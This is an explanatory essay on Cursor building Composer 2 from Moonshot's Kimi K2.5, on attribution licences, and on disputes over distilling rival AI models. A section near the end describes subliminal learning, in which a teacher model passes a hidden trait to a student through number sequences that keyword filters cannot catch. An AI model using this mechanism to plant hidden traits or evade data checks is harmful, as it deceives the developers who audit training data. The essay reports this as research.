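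Reinforcement learning can also make a model use abilities it already had, as researchers found when they trained a Qwen model with random rewards. Cursor argues that its training did more than this, because it raised the best score among several attempts as well as the average. The result supports Cursor's argument but doesn't prove it. If Kimi could already solve a problem once in 100 attempts, it would have a 7.7 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If training raised the rate to once in ten, that chance would rise to 57 percent without the model learning any new solution.

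### Whether only a quarter came from Kimi

Robinson confirmed the connection but said in Cursor's defence that roughly a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot.

Cursor hasn't published the totals, but Moonshot's side is easy to estimate. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32.6 billion weights per token, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30.5 trillion tokens, including the 15.5 trillion for the earlier K2. At six operations per weight per token, that is

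$$6\times(32.6\times10^{9})\times(30.5\times10^{12})\approx 6.0\times10^{24}$$

operations. Cursor's three-quarters would then be about 1.8 × 10²⁵. At the speed and price DeepSeek reported for training V3, this would take some 15 million GPU-hours and cost about $30 million. Cursor used newer chips, so these figures are very rough, but the amount is affordable for a company that Natural 20 reports was earning $2 billion a year. The claim is plausible, though outsiders can't verify it.

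The ratio depends heavily on what Robinson counted. If the base included only the second half of Kimi's pretraining, the 15 trillion tokens that turned K2 into K2.5, Cursor's part would be about 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding K2's original training would raise Kimi's share from 25 to 40 percent. Cursor may also have counted the computing used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, but not the equivalent work at Moonshot. Much of Cursor's training used low-precision arithmetic, which newer chips do faster, so counting operations would give a different ratio from counting GPU-hours or dollars.

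A count of the final runs would also leave out experiments and other preparation, which used most of the energy in Meta's first LLaMA project. Cursor ran many experiments of its own but didn't have to pay for Moonshot's.

Even an exact compute ratio would be a poor measure of contribution. Stanford fine-tuned Alpaca with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train its base model, but the fine-tuning turned a model that often ignored instructions into a usable chatbot. Judging by compute would give Stanford almost no credit for that improvement.

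Moonshot's share of the compute probably understates how much its base model contributed to Composer 2. Cursor reports that during continued pretraining, the loss fell by about the same amount each time the training so far doubled. If all the training followed this pattern, Cursor's three-quarters of the compute would amount to two doublings, from a quarter of the total to all of it. Going from a thousandth of Moonshot's compute to all of it takes ten doublings. The comparison is crude because reinforcement learning teaches different things from pretraining, but early training generally achieves more per operation.

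If Kimi accounted for only a quarter of the compute, Cursor could have made an equivalent base by increasing its own compute spending by a third, or about $10 million at DeepSeek's rates, but it chose not to. Moonshot had already collected the text, solved the problems that made training unstable and found a design that worked, and that work was presumably worth more to Cursor than the compute.

Robinson's figure is a fair answer to Fynn's remark that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". But it has little bearing on whether Cursor should have named Kimi, because customers who care which models they use would want to know about Kimi whether its share was a quarter or a half.

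### The Kimi K2.5 attribution clause

Moonshot released K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one extra condition, which a commenter on Hacker News quoted. Commercial products that use K2.5 or "any derivative works thereof" must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on their user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) has the same condition for K2, with that model's name.

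Exceeding either threshold triggers the clause. Cursor was probably far below the user limit, since SiliconANGLE put its daily users at just over a million. But $2 billion a year in revenue is about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue limit. Cursor might argue that only revenue from Composer 2 counts. That reading seems strained, because the clause refers to the product's user interface and customers use Composer 2 through the Cursor editor.

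Composer 2 is clearly a derivative, and the clause has no exception for a company that adds a lot of its own training. It also applies to any commercial use, so Cursor couldn't avoid it by keeping the weights on a server. Naming Kimi in a technical report doesn't satisfy the clause, because the credit has to appear in the user interface.

Moonshot emphasised in its statement that Cursor had used Fireworks, but the quoted clause does not exempt companies that use a hosting partner. Cursor also seems to have handled the weights itself. Chan and colleagues describe sending updated weights from Cursor's training machines to Fireworks, which used them to generate the attempts for reinforcement learning.

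However, Moonshot owns whatever rights the licence relies on and can give a customer different terms. If its agreement with Fireworks let Cursor use Kimi without displaying the name, Cursor didn't breach anything. The word "authorized" suggests some agreement of this kind, and Moonshot hasn't publicly repeated Du's complaint. But the statement doesn't mention the display requirement, so it's unclear whether Moonshot had waived it or decided not to enforce it.

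Four months later, in July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under a licence that explicitly addresses use through hosting partners. The licence keeps the display rule, with the new model's name, but exempts anyone who uses the model through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". A company in Cursor's position could now leave Kimi's name off its product if it used the model through a certified partner.

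K3's licence is stricter for companies that sell access to the model itself. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year, they need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. This rule wouldn't cover a code editor with K3 built into particular features. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and doesn't claim it is open source.

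### Do attribution clauses work?

Moonshot's clause caused debate as soon as K2 came out. In July 2025, Maffulli asked an Open Source Initiative mailing list about it in *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025). Badgeware is software whose licence requires users to display the author's name or logo.

The Cursor case mostly supports Lambert's view that such branding terms have rarely stuck. Composer 2 was a prominent product well above the revenue limit, yet Moonshot learned about the missing credit from a stray identifier. If Cursor had renamed the model, Moonshot might have had only the tokenizer as evidence. A company required to credit its base model can often hide that it used one.

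Meta's rule that new models' names must begin with "Llama" has had mixed results. DeepSeek and MiniCPM's developers put the word later in the name, but they still credited Meta where every user would see it. They probably did so more out of custom than because of the rule, since DeepSeek also put "Qwen" in model names without having to. Meta has since dropped the rule for Muse Glimmer.

The Kimi clause still had some use. It gave Du a specific breach of licence to complain about, whereas critics of Yi-34B could mainly appeal to good manners. A clause like this can also lead a large company to sign a commercial agreement in which displaying the name is negotiable. Moonshot seems to have moved in that direction with K3, where customers of its partners are exempt and large hosting companies need a contract. If Moonshot mainly wants revenue, the clause may work quite well even if hardly anyone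 displays the name.

Cursor disclosed the base model more out of embarrassment than because of the licence. Robinson and Sanger named Kimi after Fynn's post had gone viral, and they did so in public statements, which the licence clause doesn't require.

### Composer 2.5 and the pressure to drop Kimi

Cursor effectively told VentureBeat's readers that it would name the base model next time, and it did so two months later with Composer 2.5. Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Cursor* on 19 May that the new model used the same open checkpoint as Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* adds that Cursor followed its published Composer 2 recipe, with further pretraining on code and then reinforcement learning, but hasn't disclosed the additional training data.

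By then Kimi had become a political problem. On 29 April two Republican-led House committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb to ask why they used Chinese models and what contact they had had with the developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The committees published their findings on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Composer 2 is a good example of hard-to-track use, since the public learned of its base model by accident.

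Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" such models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the two companies have been working together on SpaceX's Grok models, which might replace them.

Like any developer, Cursor could keep its training tasks and tools if it changed base models, but it would have to repeat much of its training, including the part that Robinson said used three-quarters of the compute.

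## Training on another company's model outputs

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi's weights, so comparing the two models' weights would reveal the connection if Cursor ever released its own. The same comparison would not reveal distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Distillation became a dispute between governments in 2026, when US agencies accused six Chinese companies of it and China replied that American companies do the same.

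### Learning from text and from probabilities

When Sorrel's developers train it on Larch's answers, they can use the same loss as in pretraining. If Larch's next word is $y$ and Sorrel gave that word a probability of $q(y)$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\ln q(y).$$

If the developers have Larch's weights, they can also see the probability $p(w)$ that Larch gave to every word $w$ in its vocabulary. They can then train Sorrel to match all of these probabilities at once:

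$$L_{\text{full}}=-\sum_w p(w)\,\ln q(w).$$

This loss is lowest when Sorrel's probabilities equal Larch's. The two models need the same vocabulary, or the developers need a way to convert between the two vocabularies.

In a simplified example, a model called Sorrel is trained on the outputs of another model, Larch. A text begins "The court found the company", and only three words can come next. The training program raises or lowers Sorrel's score for each word in proportion to a target minus Sorrel's current probability for that word. If Sorrel is trained on Larch's full probabilities, those are the targets. If it is trained on Larch's text, the target is 1 for the word Larch wrote and 0 for the other two.

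| Next word | Larch's probability | Sorrel's probability | Push from full probabilities | Push if Larch writes "liable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liable | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| guilty | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| innocent | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The full loss is 1.20, and it would fall to 0.90 if Sorrel matched Larch exactly. Larch gives "guilty" three times the probability that Sorrel does, so training on the full probabilities raises Sorrel's score for that word, while training on the single text answer lowers it. If Larch answered many times, it would write "liable" about 60 percent of the time, "guilty" 30 percent and "innocent" 10 percent, and the average change to Sorrel's scores would be the same as with full probabilities. Training on text can therefore have the same effect, but it takes many more answers.

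A company that sells access to a model usually returns only the text, or probabilities for the few most likely tokens, which is all most customers need. Larch's vocabulary has 100,352 tokens, so the full probabilities for a 500-token answer would come to about 50 million numbers, or 100 megabytes. They would also make the model easier to copy and reveal something about its design. Larch calculates all 100,352 probabilities from a list of 4,096 numbers, and a competitor who collected enough full sets of these probabilities could work out the length of that list.

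Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Developers who want to learn from a closed model normally have only the text it generates, which is the kind of data used to train Alpaca and Vicuna.

### OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation.

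The public couldn't check this claim because OpenAI and Microsoft kept the underlying records private. DeepSeek's published method for R1 relies mostly on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which doesn't need a teacher model. But DeepSeek didn't release its training examples, so outsiders can't confirm where they came from. Phrases shared with ChatGPT wouldn't settle the question, since many web pages by then contained ChatGPT's answers, and a developer could collect those answers without ever using ChatGPT.

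OpenAI repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a memo to a House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" (Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said it had detected new methods of getting around its defences. Again, only OpenAI could see the records it was describing.

### Anthropic's figures

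Anthropic gave many more details eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replacements for politically sensitive questions |
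| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis and image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

DeepSeek allegedly used Claude as a grader, which differs from ordinary distillation because the student model picks up Claude's judgement without imitating its text. The student writes its own answers, Claude scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

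Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are specific enough that the accused companies could try to rebut them, but Anthropic published only totals and one approximate example of a prompt, without logs that anyone else could check. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, and it argued for export controls on chips in the same post.

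Even complete logs would record only what somebody asked Claude, so Anthropic infers from the volume and repetitiveness of the requests that the companies trained on the answers. The inference is reasonable, since testing a rival's product rarely takes 13 million exchanges, but it doesn't show how much the answers improved the finished models.

There were enough exchanges to matter for fine-tuning, but far too few to replace pretraining. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent of the text Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. But DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason like R1.

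Anthropic also warned that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Whether they do depends on which answers the developer collects. Berkeley researchers who trained models to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 found that the models also learned to decline harmful requests, but a model trained only on coding answers would have few refusals to learn from.

### The September advisory

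The US government took up the companies' complaint that spring. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports on the White House's accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, also argued that distilled models might not keep their abilities once American companies got better at detecting distillation. In June, according to Caixin Global (2026), Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

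On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. The table combines details from Caixin Global and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | What the agencies allege |
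|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised collection from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, partly to train R1 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, with GPT-4o data used for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extraction of written reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
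| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The advisory is more precise than earlier accusations, and three agencies signed it, but its claims are still allegations. The press accounts don't mention any logs or samples that an independent researcher could examine. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of saying that the government ordered them.

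The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training costs, pointing out that it excludes data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had never presented this figure as the full cost of V3. If DeepSeek trained on American models' answers, it probably saved money on research, so the figure would be an even worse guide to the cost of developing such a model independently. But using those answers wouldn't mean that DeepSeek had misreported the GPU-hours for the final run.

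One of the agencies' recommendations is that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. As The Next Web points out, anyone wrongly flagged would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. If a company has millions of customers and few of them are distillers, even a fairly accurate detector could easily flag more innocent customers than distillers.

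### China's defence

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, so the Chinese government did most of the work of defending them publicly. It had first replied in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to make Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and were a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

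The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies. But a short gap between releases is compatible with distillation, because developers can use another model's answers during fine-tuning. Pretraining takes months, while fine-tuning took about nine days for the larger Olmo 3.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the US cybersecurity advisory by calling distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It accused the US government of using national security to protect a few companies' monopoly, and accused those companies of imposing unfair terms such as broad geographic restrictions. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms.

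The ministry denies that industrial-scale distillation took place and also argues that distillation is acceptable. Both claims could be true, but the second doesn't support the first. Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told US officials they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no firm commitments.

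### How much of the narrowing gap it explains

The account of the Chengdu talks comes from a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These documents are better public evidence of distillation than any of the accusations, because in many cases the researchers described it themselves.

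In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini to get 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Both projects are much smaller than the alleged campaigns, and neither is evidence that anyone used fraudulent accounts.

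Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and Reuters quotes no figures from them.

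The two people's view fits the technical record better. DeepSeek's latent attention and Moonshot's method of keeping K2's training stable are published inventions that other developers have tested, and questioning Claude could not have produced the trillions of tokens needed for pretraining. But distillation can greatly improve a good base model. The Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on examples generated by R1 did far better than the same model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

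That comparison involved a fairly small student and a much larger teacher, so the benefit for a model the size of Kimi K3 could be smaller. Measuring it would require training two copies of the same base model, one with outputs from American models and one without, and the companies best placed to do this have little reason to publish the results.

Distillation also leaves the student model's developer dependent on the teacher model's developer. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Kratsios makes a similar argument.

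### Chinese outputs in Western models

The Chinese ministry's claim that American companies also distil is easy to check for Nvidia. NVIDIA (2026) lists the training datasets for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, and, for most of the synthetic ones, the models that generated them.

Based on the sizes in that list, about 530 billion tokens of pretraining text came from Alibaba and DeepSeek models alone, and another 440 billion came from datasets generated by both Chinese and Western models. Together these make up about 6.6 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens Nvidia collected, though the true share may be higher because Nvidia doesn't give a size for every dataset. Nvidia also relied on an American model, Microsoft's phi-4, which generated more than 600 billion tokens.

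Much of this text is translated or rewritten web pages, so the teacher model contributes more wording than knowledge. In later training, Nvidia used Chinese models for harder work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote mathematical proofs and solved programming and science problems. One dataset of preferences between answers draws on Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax models, so models from four of the six companies in the September advisory helped train an American model. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's answers, a little of OpenAI's work may have reached Nvidia through Kimi.

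Like Nvidia, Olmo 3's developers trained on another company's model outputs. For their training pairs, they took the better answers from a large Qwen3 model and the worse ones from a tiny Qwen3 model.

This supports the ministry's point that distillation is normal, but the companies' terms differ. DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, which lets Nvidia train on their outputs, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Nvidia also lists a dataset made with GPT-5.5, and it may well have had permission, since OpenAI's terms allow exceptions.

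Nvidia has been fairly generous with credit. Besides publishing the list, it put "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. That openness could now cause it trouble. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, ask whether the October order restricting DeepSeek in US federal procurement will also affect Nemotron. A company that trained on DeepSeek's answers without saying so would be much harder to identify.

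### Meta's position

On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, took a position between Washington's and Beijing's. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they urged policymakers "not to conflate legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation". They accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a real problem, but wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of broad restrictions on distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose closed models are among the main targets of distillation, didn't sign.

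Meta went further on 10 August, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). It had distilled the model from its own Muse Spark, which nobody disputes a company may do. But Mark Zuckerberg also published an essay that day defending distillation as the freedom to "learn from anything you can observe" (quoted in Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

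Meta hadn't always taken that view. Its licences restricted training on Llama's answers until Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg's principle also doesn't account for how a developer came to observe something. Reading an answer that a user has posted online is different from opening an account, agreeing not to train on the answers and then training on them anyway.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Nvidia found that some teacher models occasionally wrote text that favoured particular political entities or promoted "nationalistic narratives". It removed these examples by searching for keywords and patterns. This works for opinions that appear in the text, but experiments from 2025 showed that a model can sometimes pass on a trait to another model through text that doesn't mention it.

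*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes showed the same obsession, answering a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it with Qwen2.5-7B. Another group found it with a small Gemma model from Google.

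The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched weights. A short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student with a small change δ to its weights. For any input, this alters the teacher's output by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each weight affects each output. In the simplest case, one small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

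$$\Delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta,$$

where η is the step size. To see whether the step moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change, multiply the two lists of changes entry by entry and add up the products:

$$\delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether the input is about cats or numbers. If the models had started from different random values, the same position in their tables would have different functions. The student could then learn to continue the numbers without moving closer to the teacher's preference for certain animals. The calculation covers only one small step, and the trait may still be too weak to notice.

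These results mean that when two models share a base, checking the training text isn't enough to rule out an inherited trait. Such pairs must be common, since more than two-thirds of new derivatives start from Qwen. If a developer fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B on answers from somebody else's fine-tune of the same model, the new model could pick up a bias that no keyword search would find.

Hidden traits of this kind are unlikely to have passed between the models in the disputed cases, because nobody has suggested that DeepSeek or Moonshot started from Claude's weights, and Nvidia pretrained Nemotron itself. Ordinary distillation could still transfer style, opinions and mistakes that are visible in the text.

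Subliminal learning may also occur in fewer cases than it first seemed. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs fewer computing resources than adjusting all of a model's weights. Its experiments used open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is right, developers who adjust all the weights have less to worry about, but the concern remains for the many hobbyists who use LoRA.

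### Terms, investment and credit

American companies complain most often that distillers break their terms of use. A developer who accepts a contract that forbids training a competitor and then trains one has clearly breached it, and using false accounts makes the breach worse. But the contract binds only the people who accepted it, and someone who downloads a public collection of ChatGPT conversations may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

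Breaking a contract is different from stealing. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that US companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. China's complaint about unfair terms has some merit if a few companies control the best models and all impose similar bans, but unfair terms wouldn't excuse lying to get an account.

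Even without a contract, Anthropic and OpenAI could still object that they pay for the research and training while a rival gets some of the result for the price of the answers. Suppose the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint averaged 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens. Anthropic would have received about $480,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing Claude. It sets its prices for people who want to use the answers, and they would make little sense if every customer were training a competitor.

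Still, companies have never had a general right to stop rivals from learning from their products. Distillers must also pay for their own pretraining, and when they release their weights, as most of the accused companies do, the public benefits. The investment argument is strongest against a company that copies a particular costly skill soon after a rival releases it, as Anthropic says MiniMax tried to do, and much weaker against a university team that trains on 5,000 answers.

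A ban on training with a model's outputs discourages disclosure, because a developer who credits the seller admits to breaking its terms. Permission with a condition, such as Meta's naming rule for Llama 3.1, at least lets developers name their source without admitting a violation. Missing credit would otherwise be the easiest problem to fix. DeepSeek named the base model in each of its R1 distillations, and Nvidia names the teacher models for each dataset.

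Defenders of distillation often reply that the teacher models were also trained on other people's text. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that leading US AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over training data. Meta's use of Books3 to train the first LLaMA is an early example. If a company may train on a novel without the author's permission because training is a form of learning, it's hard to see why a rival shouldn't be allowed to train on the company's chatbot outputs without permission.

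The companies can answer that they object to broken contracts, and that a novelist whose book turns up in a dataset has no contract with them. This is a real difference, but the same argument supports any website whose terms forbid collecting its text for training. A company that wants courts to enforce its own terms should expect to respect those websites' terms too.

The reply exposes an inconsistency but doesn't show that distillation is harmless. If OpenAI wronged the writers whose work it trained on, DeepSeek doesn't correct that by training on OpenAI's answers. DeepSeek also benefits from those writers' work, through OpenAI's model, and is even less likely to know who they are.
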